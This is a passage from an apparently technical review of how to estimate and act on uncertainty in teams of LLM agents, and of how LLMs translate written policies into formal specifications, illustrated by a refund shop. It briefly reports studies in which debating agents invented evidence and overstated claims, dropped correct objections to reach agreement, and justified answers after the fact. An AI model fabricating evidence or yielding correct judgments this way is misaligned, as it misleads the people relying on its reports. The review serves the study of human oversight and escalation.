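Wrongly assuming independence can make the estimated error rate too low or too high, depending on how the next agent uses the messages. If it takes a majority vote, the estimate is 10.4% when the true rate is 20%. With full acceptance and a reader that makes no mistakes of its own, PropUQ-MAS instead computes the last row, which gives a cautious but much too high estimate of 48.8% when the true rate is 20%.

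In the painter example, the maths and science agents made the same mistake, and the rule counted it twice. Without the independence assumption, the same inputs only narrow the summariser's risk to between 0.27 and 0.565. The risk is 0.27 if the errors overlap as much as possible and 0.565 if they never overlap.

Double counting can arise even when the agents have no blind spots in common. In a peer group of four, for example, each agent might read everything written before it. If the first agent is wrong 20% of the time, and the others make no mistakes of their own but accept all they read, every agent is wrong exactly when the first one is, so each has a true risk of 20%. The rule gives 20% for the second agent, 36% for the third and 59% for the fourth, because the first agent's error reaches the later agents by several routes and the rule counts each route as a separate risk.

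Agents on different models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures, so upgrading every agent may make a team more accurate but less diverse.

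The same study used some models as judges of others. A judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This undermines another part of the derivation, which assumes that an agent's own errors are independent of the errors it accepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that a misleading context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document, can make an agent more likely both to err and to accept errors.

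Newer papers also report correlated errors across models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

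On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The paper cites this as evidence that the group "knows" the answer, but the evidence is weak because, if a question has four options, 15 agents guessing at random will include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Ranking outputs and giving a probability

An inflated risk score can still be useful if riskier outputs reliably get higher scores. Even if a score of 0.59 should be 0.20, the shop can send its 50 riskiest refunds each day to a person. If the shop wants to pay automatically whenever the risk is below 5%, the scores must also be calibrated.

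Liu and colleagues define $r_v$ as a probability, and their tests show that it ranks outputs better than local uncertainty does. But AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so the tests don't establish that 46.9% of the answers with a score of 0.469 are wrong. The shop would have to check this on past refunds before using the number as a threshold.

*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) presents CAGE-CAL, a method for panels of agents that all answer the same question and choose the most common answer. It aims to give a usable probability that the chosen answer is correct, taking into account the dependence between agents. The share of agents that voted for the answer, the obvious measure of confidence, can be too low or too high. When agents answer alone, the wrong ones often scatter over many answers, so a right answer may win with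 only a modest share. When agents read each other's answers, they may gather around a wrong one, which makes the share too high.

The panels had up to 20 agents, made from four small open models and five styles of prompt. Huang and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of agents tended to be right or wrong together. For two agents with different models and prompts that answered alone, the correlation was about 0.35. The following features raised it:

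| Feature | Increase in correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain, in which each agent reads all earlier answers | 0.18 |
| Debate, in which all agents read each other's answers once | 0.12 |
| Same model family | 0.10 |
| Tree, in which answers pass up through layers | 0.07 |
| Central agent that reads answers from separate workers | 0.01 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.01 |

Giving copies of one model different instructions is a common way to build a team, but it does little to make the agents' errors independent. Using different models helps more, and so does limiting what the agents read before they answer.

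Reading other agents' answers can also correct errors, a benefit these figures leave out. In chains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 31.7% of the agents that were right alone became wrong after reading other answers, while 9.5% of the wrong ones became right. Average accuracy still rose slightly because so many agents had been wrong to begin with. In chains on school maths, more than half of the wrong agents became right, and 6% of the right ones became wrong.

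For each question, CAGE-CAL builds a graph of the panel of agents. Its links record which agents read each other's output, which share a model, a prompt or an answer, and how often each pair succeeded or failed together on similar questions. It builds a second graph for the same agents answering the same question without communicating. A neural network reads both graphs and the difference between them, and estimates the probability that the panel's answer is right.

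Huang and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The results, averaged over five benchmarks and five arrangements, show how different calibration is from ranking:

| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 18.0% | 0.728 |
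| Share of votes, rescaled on labelled examples | 7.0% | 0.726 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6% | 0.836 |

Rescaling the vote share removed most of the calibration error but did not improve the ranking, because a panel with 80% agreement still got much the same score however that agreement had come about. CAGE-CAL improved the ranking by using information about who had influenced whom. When Huang and colleagues left one arrangement out of the training and tested on it, CAGE-CAL still had an AUROC of 0.822 and a calibration error of 6.6%.

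The method needs 300 labelled questions for training and 100 for adjustment in each benchmark. The network also receives the name of the benchmark as an input, so a shop that started to handle warranty claims as well as refunds would probably have to collect new labels. Adding the comparison with agents answering alone, which gives the method its name, raised the network's AUROC only from 0.813 to 0.819, so a developer could skip the extra run and keep most of the benefit.

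### Repeating the whole run

PropUQ-MAS and CAGE-CAL assess the risk of error in the links between agents. *Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents MATU, a method that instead runs the entire team 10 times on the same task and measures how much the runs differ. MATU extends the idea behind semantic entropy from a single answer to everything the agents write while working.

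An embedding model first turns each message or tool result into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The lists from one agent in one run form a matrix $E_k$, with one row per step. Because some runs take more steps than others, Chen and colleagues stack the matrices into a "ragged tensor", a three-dimensional array whose layers can have different numbers of rows.

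They compress this block with a technique called PARAFAC2. In its standard form, it approximates every matrix as

$$E_k \approx U_k S_k V^{\top}.$$

The matrix $V$ contains a small number $R$ of patterns that all the runs share. $S_k$ sets how strongly each pattern appears in matrix $k$, and $U_k$ sets where it appears among the steps. If the ten runs follow much the same reasoning, a few shared patterns can reproduce them well. If one run looks up the 14-day rule, another the 30-day rule and a third asks the customer for a receipt, a few patterns will leave a large error. MATU's uncertainty score is this reconstruction error, added up over different numbers of patterns:

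$$U = \sum_{R=1}^{R_{\max}} \lVert \mathcal{X} - \hat{\mathcal{X}}_R \rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the original block and $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_R$ its reconstruction from $R$ patterns. In this form the score does not correct for length, so long runs may score higher than short ones even when they are equally consistent.

Chen and colleagues tested MATU with three multi-agent frameworks: Camel, in which two agents take turns; AutoGen, in which a central agent assigns the work; and AnyMac, which picks the next agent during the run. They used GPT-4o and two small open models on three benchmarks. MATU had a higher AUROC than every alternative in all 27 combinations of framework, model and benchmark. Its AUROC was often modest, from 0.55 to 0.75, and never exceeded 0.68 with GPT-4o.

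Two later comparisons were less favourable. Huang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.596 for MATU, well below the simple share of votes, although they applied it to the agents' final answers and not to their full reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared it with their own rule for Qwen3-8B's chain on medical questions:

| Method | AUROC | PRR | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.600 | 0.217 | 4.1 |
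| Stated confidence with PropUQ-MAS | 0.791 | 0.482 | 4.3 |
| Token probabilities | 0.754 | 0.496 | 1.1 |
| Token probabilities with PropUQ-MAS | 0.842 | 0.624 | 1.3 |
| UProp | 0.650 | 0.330 | 11.3 |
| MATU | 0.718 | 0.373 | 41.4 |

MATU requires more computation than PropUQ-MAS by design, since it needs ten runs instead of one. The difference in quality is less certain because it was measured on one model and one benchmark. Liu and colleagues also had to write their own versions of MATU and UProp because the official code was not available.

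Repetition has a more basic drawback when agents take actions. The refund shop cannot issue the same refund ten times to compare the results, so it would have to run the team in a simulation or stop each run before the payment. The score is also available only after all the runs have finished, and it describes the whole task, so the reviewer cannot use it to judge a particular message. But MATU needs no labelled examples, token probabilities or honest reports from the agents, which makes it suitable for pre-release testing of a team built on closed models.

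*CoE* (2026) introduces Collaborative Entropy, a simpler measure that uses repeated answers from several different models to the same question. It adds the semantic entropy within each model to a measure of how far each model's answers lie from the group's average. If three models are each certain of a different refund rule, the average of their semantic entropies is zero, but Collaborative Entropy is high because the models disagree. In tests with three small open models on two sets of factual questions, it gave better uncertainty estimates than standard measures of entropy or disagreement, and adding more models of different kinds increased its advantage. Like semantic entropy and MATU, it cannot detect an error that all the runs share.

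## Deciding when a group of agents may act without a human

A risk estimate is useful to the refund shop only if it helps the shop decide whether to let the payment agent pay a refund or escalate the case to a person. The simplest rule is to act as soon as all the agents agree. In *From Debate to Decision* (April 2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested that rule on debating agents and proposed a replacement, Conformal Social Choice.

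Wang and colleagues had agents debate multiple-choice exam questions. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer, an outcome the paper calls wrong consensus. Including questions on which the agents had agreed from the start, wrong consensus occurred in 586 of 4,158 cases. A system that acted on every unanimous answer would have been wrong on 14.6% of them.

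### Why debating agents agree on wrong answers

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, trace false agreement to the goal the debate gives the agents. They had pairs of agents look for errors in another model's answers. If the goal is consensus, an agent can reach it by dropping an objection, even a correct one. When they paired a strong agent with a weak one, the strong agent gave up correct judgments. Which agent was right had little effect on the outcome of disputed cases, and the pair performed at about the average of its two members.

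They also give a mathematical argument. Let $M$ be everything the agents could tell a judge and $\Phi(M)$ the part that survives the push for agreement. For an ideal judge with error rate $R$,

$$R(\Phi(M)) \ge R(M),$$

because a judge who has all the messages can always ignore some of them. The inequality is strict if the lost objections would sometimes have changed the verdict. This does not tell us how much a real debate loses. *The Cost of Consensus* gives one example: *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that at least one agent in a team built on the small model Ministral-3-8B found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses explain little of the difference.

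Telling the agents to compete does not help. When Chen and colleagues assigned them opposite sides, the agents invented evidence and overstated their claims, and most pairs did far worse than the better agent alone. A third set of instructions, which told the agents to add missing evidence, concede correct points and check their own claims, brought a small but real gain. Averaged over repeated runs, it beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points out of 100 on a score that rewards finding every error.

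Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the influence of other agents from the benefit of extra thinking time by comparing debate with a control in which agents reconsidered a question for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Across three small open models, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with the control. Batra and colleagues also forced agents to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that later changed their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer when forced to respond, compared with 22.3% in the control. The reasoning these agents wrote afterwards therefore often justified a choice they had already made.

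An agent can correct a mistake by adopting a peer's answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that when a correct peer was available, GPT-4o agents made more helpful switches than harmful ones, after adjusting for how much initial support each answer had. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of the majority answer in engineering from 67.6% to 80.0%. Debate can therefore improve the answers even if it makes agreement a less reliable sign that they are correct.

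Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, measured how well agreement between agents detects wrong answers to medical exam questions before and after the agents consult. Three agents voted, read a report that summarised their analyses, and voted again. The AUROC of agreement for detecting wrong answers fell from 0.62–0.69 before the report to 0.54–0.57 after it. On American exam questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if the first votes had also been unanimous, but only 58% to 63% if the first votes had been split two to one.

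Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using the votes agents cast before they communicate to decide whether to escalate. When Qwen3-32B answered 80% of the American questions and deferred the rest, 10.2% of its answers were wrong if the first votes determined which questions to defer, compared with 15.5% if the final votes did. The refund shop could adopt this rule without any labelled cases, but it could not choose an error rate in advance.

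### From stated probabilities to a set of answers

Conformal Social Choice starts with a debate between three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The debate lasts four rounds. In each round, every model reads a summary of the previous round and states a probability for every possible answer. If model $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the probability $\pi_i(y \mid x)$, the group's probability is the average

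$$P(y \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Averaging the models' stated probabilities preserves information that a vote loses, since a model that is 60% sure contributes less than one that is 99% sure. But those probabilities may be far too high, and averaging does not correct that.

Conformal prediction works even with badly calibrated probabilities. It uses $n$ labelled cases to find out how little probability the group sometimes gives to the correct answer. Each labelled case gets a score $s_i = 1 - P(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $y_i$ is the correct answer, so a high score means that the group thought the correct answer unlikely. The developer chooses a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in place

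$$m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest score. For a new question, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, which gives the set

$$C(x) = \{y : P(y \mid x) \ge 1-\hat q\}.$$

The guarantee, called marginal coverage, is that this set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

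Suppose the refund shop has four possible decisions: a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal, or a request for a receipt. It scores 99 past cases whose right decision it knows. The 95th smallest score is 0.70, so the cut-off for new cases is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. In a new case, the averaged probabilities are 0.60 for a full refund, 0.33 for a partial refund, 0.05 for a refusal and 0.02 for a receipt request. Two decisions reach the cut-off, so a person chooses between a full and a partial refund. If the probabilities had been 0.80 for a full refund and 0.15 for a partial one, only the full refund would have remained and the system would have paid it. If no decision had reached 0.30, the set would have been empty and a person would have reviewed the case from the beginning.

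The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Random draws from one pile of refunds satisfy this. The score of the correct decision in the new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the scores of the 99 labelled cases. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the correct decision. The guarantee still holds if the probability estimates are poor, but the sets are larger.

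The shop needs at least 19 labelled cases for a 5% miss rate and 99 for a 1% miss rate. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores, so the only safe set is the one that contains every possible answer.

### What the sets caught

The main test used eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options each. Wang and colleagues used half the questions in each subject to set a threshold for each round, and the other half for testing. With a 95% target, coverage averaged over 20 random splits was between 94.4% and 95.6% in every subject and round, as the theory predicts.

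In the final round, the agents agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases. The method flagged 480 of these (81.9%) because the set contained more than one answer. It also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases in which the agents agreed on the right answer. A person would have to review nearly 1,600 unanimous answers to catch the 480 errors. About 4% of the unanimous answers that the method did not flag were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

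The results differed greatly by subject:

| Subject | Questions answered automatically | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.2% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 87.2% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 78.8% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 73.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 54.1% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 52.6% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 34.2% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
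| Law | 6.2% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

(The first column of figures comes from a system that acts in the first round in which one answer remains. The other two come from the final round.)

In mathematics, the method flagged only 4 of the 35 wrong-consensus cases because the sets were allowed to miss the correct answer 5% of the time. The 35 cases were 5.2% of the mathematics questions, so nearly all of them were within that allowance. A developer who wants to catch these errors has to choose a lower tolerated miss rate.

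Law has the opposite problem. The majority answer was right only about two-thirds of the time, so a set that contains the right answer 95% of the time must often include answers that the agents considered very unlikely. The cut-off in the final round was 0.003, and the average set contained 6.9 of the ten options. In law, the method flagged almost all the wrong answers and almost all the right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Because law accounted for 162 of the 586 wrong-consensus cases, its high flag rate raises the overall figure of 81.9%.

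When the system acted before the final round, it was right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% for acting on agreement. Wang and colleagues stress that the improvement came from leaving more of the hard questions to people, not from better reasoning by the agents. The 90.0% figure, for law, rests on only about 30 questions.

Two other tests, with four options per question, showed the same trade-off. On logic questions (LogiQA), the method flagged 90.8% of wrong consensus answers and 74.2% of correct ones. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), it flagged 87.3% of wrong consensus answers and 61.6% of correct ones.

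### What the method adds to a simple threshold

A developer could skip the conformal calculation and let the system act whenever the highest averaged probability is at least 0.95. On the same final-round cases, this rule did about as well:

| Rule | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
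| Highest probability below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The similarity is unsurprising because the conformal rule also uses a threshold. Its prediction set contains more than one answer exactly when the second most likely answer reaches the cut-off.

In mathematics, the fixed threshold of 0.95 was arguably the better choice. It flagged 21 of the 35 cases in which the agents agreed on a wrong answer, while the alternative flagged 4. It also flagged about 40 correct answers, compared with 4 for the alternative. If these were payments, a shop would probably accept about 36 more unnecessary reviews to stop 17 more wrong payments.

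The conformal method's first advantage is that its threshold is set to meet an error rate chosen in advance. A fixed threshold of 0.95 has no known relation to the error rate, and a tuned threshold is supported only by its results on past cases. The coverage guarantee also limits wrong actions, because the system can act on a wrong answer only if the correct one is missing from the set. With a 5% miss rate and a fixed number of rounds, wrong automatic actions make up at most 5% of all cases on average.

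Its second advantage is that the person who takes over receives a list of the remaining candidates. In chemistry the list had 1.8 answers on average, which could save a reviewer time, but a list of seven out of ten possible answers to a law question is much less useful. The experiments involved no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether such lists help people decide correctly.

### Where the guarantee stops

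Coverage is an average over all cases, and it can be much lower among the cases the system decides automatically. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refunds, the sets miss the right decision in 50 of them, and the system acts only on the 100 refunds whose sets contain a single decision. If all 50 misses fall among those 100, half of the automatic decisions are wrong although coverage is exactly 95%. Nothing this bad happened in the tests, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The average can also hide low coverage in a small category, such as warranty disputes among thousands of ordinary returns. If the shop had enough labelled cases in each category, it could set a separate threshold for each, as Wang and colleagues did for each subject.

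Exchangeability is hard to maintain in a running business. A new returns policy or a rush of Christmas gifts changes the population of cases, and an update to one of the models changes the scores. After any of these changes, the coverage guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. The experiments do not show how quickly coverage would fall, because Wang and colleagues split each set of questions at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable. Even with random splitting, coverage on a single split can be below the target. When they replaced Qwen-3 with Amazon Nova Pro and set new thresholds, coverage in physics was only 90.5% to 92.6%.

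The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that acts as soon as a round leaves only one answer saves computation, but it has four chances to act on a wrong answer. If each round's set misses the correct answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four sets misses it could be as high as 20%. In the mathematics test, wrong automatic answers still made up only about 5% of all questions with early stopping, but the guarantee does not cover that result.

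Limiting the miss rate to 1.25% in each of the four rounds would restore the guarantee, but the sets would probably become too large to be useful. At a 1% miss rate, the average final set in law contained 9.2 of the ten options, and in psychology the average set grew from 6.0 options in the first round to 8.7 in the last. The debate causes this growth. As the agents become surer of a wrong answer, they give the correct one a probability close to zero, and a strict miss rate makes the threshold depend on these cases. It is simpler to run all four rounds every time, which takes 12 model calls per question.

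All the tests were multiple choice. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a choice between four refund decisions but not the wording of a reply to the customer. If there are only two options, such as "pay" and "refuse", a flagged set contains both and gives the reviewer no new information.

### Setting a budget for wrong actions

In June 2026, largely the same team published *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which addresses early stopping. Its method lets the user set a budget $\beta$, the largest share of all cases in which the system may act and be wrong. The models and the four-round debate are the same as before.

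After each round, the system summarises the debate in two numbers: the highest averaged probability and its lead over the second highest. It then finds the $k$ labelled cases with the most similar numbers in that round and calculates the share $\hat q_k$ in which the group's answer was right. This share may be too optimistic, so the system subtracts two corrections:

$$L = \max_{k}\left[\hat q_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\log(12/\delta)}{2k}}\right].$$

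The term $b_k$ accounts for differences between similar cases, and the square root accounts for sampling error with $k$ cases. In each of up to four rounds, the system tries $k = 128$, 256 and 512 and keeps the highest result. (The 12 is three values of $k$ times four rounds.) The system acts in the first round where $L$ is high enough and escalates the case if $L$ is never high enough.

The budget determines how high $L$ must be. Wang and colleagues reserve 3 percentage points of it ($\delta = 0.03$) for the possibility that the sample is misleading and another 2 for information lost in the two-number summary. A budget of 20% therefore leaves 15%, so $L$ must be at least 85%. Suppose the group was right in 97% of the 512 past refunds most similar to a new one. Subtracting 3 points for dissimilarity and 7.6 for chance gives an $L$ of about 86%, so the shop pays the refund.

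If the assumptions hold, wrong actions stay within the budget even though the stopping round depends on the debate. Conformal Social Choice has no such result, but the new method's guarantee needs two assumptions that the earlier method's did not. The correction $b_k$ must be large enough, and the two-number summary must not make an answer look more than 2 points more reliable than the full debate would. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can expose a bad violation but, they acknowledge, cannot prove either assumption.

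The budgets also have to be large. With a budget of 10%, $L$ would have to reach 95%, but even 512 similar cases without an error give at most 92.4% after the correction for chance. No model could pass, so the system automated nothing at that budget. With a budget of 15%, it automated 29.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions and answered 98.0% of those correctly.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues set each budget as a multiple of the agents' error rate on that task. Four of the six tests had enough data for the method to work reliably:

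| Test | Error rate if the system always acts | Budget | Questions automated | Accuracy when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |

Wrong actions made up only 2.3% to 4.4% of all questions, but the theorem guarantees a much weaker bound. The guarantees add almost nothing, because in all four tests a system that always acted on the final answer would also have stayed within the budget.

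Tying the budget to the error rate can also give the least reliable agents the most freedom. When Wang and colleagues applied the same multiple to each MMLU-Pro subject's error rate, law received a budget of 80%. The system acted on 74.3% of the law questions and was right on 73.0% of those. Mathematics, where the agents were most accurate, received a budget of 14%, and the system never acted on the mathematics questions. With one budget for all subjects, accuracy when acting was between 91.5% and 96.8% in every subject. A shop should base its budget on the cost of a wrong payment rather than on how often its agents err.

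The method makes less progress on the other limitations. It compares each case with similar past cases, which should help with the problem of averages, but its main theorem still limits wrong actions only as a share of all cases. The labelled and new cases must still be exchangeable, and the tests were again multiple choice. The method also needs far more labelled data. With a 15% budget on MMLU-Pro, automation fell from 26.8% to 0.1% when the number of cases available for comparison was reduced from 5,319 to 1,329.

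Early stopping brought little extra automation. The full method automated 71.1% of the MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 69.1% for a version that acted only after the final round. The benefit was speed, since the full method stopped after 2.2 rounds on average. An ordinary confidence threshold again did about as well once Wang and colleagues tuned it to automate about the same share of questions, with accuracy within 0.4 points of their method's on all four tests.

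The medical experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the assumption about the two-number summary. Both numbers describe the current round, so they don't directly record whether the agents disagreed at the start. In the experiment, the accuracy of unanimous answers differed by at least 18 points depending on that history, while the budget reserves only 2 points for lost information. Wang and colleagues' check added two more numbers from the same round, so it could not have revealed this kind of loss. The comparison is indirect because the models and questions were different. An agent that has changed its mind may also state a lower probability, which would preserve part of the history. The method could include the first votes in its summary, although each additional number makes close matches rarer.

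The shop could use the first votes more easily with Conformal Social Choice. The shop would run a fixed number of rounds, act only if one decision remained, and also escalate every case in which the agents had disagreed before the debate. This extra rule can only reduce the number of automatic actions, so wrong automatic actions would still make up at most 5% of all cases on average, as long as new refunds resembled the labelled ones. People would have to review more cases, including many in which the debate had corrected an early mistake.

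## Translating written rules into formal specifications

A shop may want a person to decide some refunds however confident the agents are, so its written policy might be "a manager must approve refunds over 100 dollars". Someone has to translate this policy into a formula before a program can check the workflow against it or a monitor can enforce it while the agents run. An LLM can do this in seconds. The formula is usually well formed but much less often correct, partly because the sentence has more than one meaning.

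### One sentence, two formulas

Take the trace of a single order. Let "big" stand for a payment of more than 100 dollars, "ok" for a manager's approval and **W** for the weaker version of "until". One translation of the policy is

$$(\lnot\,\text{big})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{ok},$$

which forbids large payments until a manager has approved. After that single approval it allows any number of them. If the shop wants a new approval for every large payment, it needs a longer formula:

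$$\big((\lnot\,\text{big})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{ok}\big)\ \land\ \mathbf{G}\big(\text{big} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\big((\lnot\,\text{big})\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{ok}\big)\big).$$

Here **X** means "at the next step", so every large payment closes the gate again until the next approval. The two formulas disagree about some runs:

| Run | One approval per order | One approval per payment |
|---|---|---|
| approve, pay 150 | allowed | allowed |
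| pay 150, approve | forbidden | forbidden |
| approve, pay 150, pay 150 | allowed | forbidden |
| approve, approve, pay 150, pay 120 | allowed | forbidden |
| pay 75, pay 75 | allowed | allowed |

Both formulas are valid LTL, and the English sentence supports either. In the third run, the payment agent repeats a step and pays twice, which only the stricter formula forbids. But the stricter formula also forbids the fourth run, in which a manager approves two refunds together before the agent pays them. The shop could solve this by numbering its refunds and applying the stricter formula to each number separately.

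In the last run, two payments of 75 dollars add up to 150, but neither is "big", so both formulas allow them. This is correct if "refunds over 100 dollars" refers to single payments, but wrong if it refers to the total for an order. The definition of "big" determines which reading is used, so someone who reviews only the formula will not see that choice.

### How often LLMs translate correctly

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested translation into the planning domain definition language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the facts at the start and the facts that should hold at the end, and a separate program called a planner searches for actions that lead from one to the other. The tasks came from three simple domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

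Two PDDL files can describe the same problem differently, for example when one goal omits a fact that must be true anyway. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that fills in such facts, turns both files into graphs of objects and relations, and tests whether the graphs match. Earlier evaluations had mostly checked whether a planner could solve the translated problem, but a translation can pass that test even if it describes a different problem from the original.

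Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model after extra training on the task, Gemma 2 27B, wrote 34.2% correctly.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they probably understated even GPT-4o's understanding of the goals. Many errors came from models adding object types, a PDDL feature that two of the domains do not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the grading ignored the added types. Even so, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for LLM agents, bases its claim that specification is the field's bottleneck largely on the same two percentages.

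For temporal logic, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (*nl2spec*, 2023) asked five experts for sentences they expected to be difficult for a neural network. They collected 36, each with the formula its author intended. One has the same structure as the refund policy: "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand."

The tool has an LLM translate the sentence and also list which fragment of the formula came from which words. The user can then correct a fragment and run the translation again. With OpenAI's Codex as the model, the results were:

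| Condition | Correct formulas |
|---|---|
| Codex with two general examples | 16 of 36 (44.4%) |
| Codex with four examples from the test set | 21 of 36 (58.3%) |
| Codex with two general examples, after people edited fragments | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |

The middle row is inflated because the four examples stayed in the test, and Codex had previously failed on three of them.

Some mistakes were errors of logic. Codex translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as **G**(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold at all times. In the shop, "whenever the agent pays a refund, it records the reason" would then require the agent to pay refunds at every moment. Other mistakes came from ambiguous English. For "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant that b holds now or one step later, while Codex required it exactly two steps later. At least nine of the 36 sentences were ambiguous,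 and the scoring accepted only the expert's intended reading.

The 86.1% result shows that people can repair most translations by editing fragments in at most three rounds, but not that the shop's manager could. Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves and could compare each translation with the intended formula, whereas the manager would first have to notice the error without one.

Newer models still write specifications that are well-formed but incorrect, at least in other formal languages. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a verification company, collects several results from 2026. When frontier models described real software in TLA+, a language for modelling concurrent systems, they scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. In one case, Claude was asked to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. It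 wrote essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

Another agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4o's on Planetarium, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

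The reference specifications used to score models are also unreliable. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verifiable programs in Lean. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. The scoring also failed when a model's specification and the reference followed different but defensible readings of the same text, as the two refund formulas do. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore partly reflect flaws in the benchmark, and a high score is weak evidence of ability if half of the references are doubtful.

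### Checking plans by translating them

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used translation as one step in a complete procedure for checking whether a plan is valid. They gave an LLM a planning problem in English and a proposed plan. The study tested single LLMs, not teams of agents.

The LLM first writes a model of the plan for NuSMV, a standard model checker. For a refund plan, facts such as "the manager has approved" would become true-or-false variables. Each action has preconditions and effects on the variables, and a counter keeps the actions in the planned order. The LLM also writes an LTL formula requiring that the goal is eventually true. NuSMV then checks the model against the formula to decide whether the plan is valid.

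Ramani and colleagues compared this procedure with simply asking the same LLM for a verdict. The F1 score in the table combines precision (how many of the plans it called valid were valid) and recall (how many of the valid plans it recognised):

| Method | No verdict | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 with model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% | 96.3% |
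| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

GPT-5's headline F1 of 96.3% excludes the 6.9% of cases in which NuSMV could not read the output. Counting those as errors would lower accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%. Without the model checker, GPT-5 made fewer mistakes and took about a third of the time.

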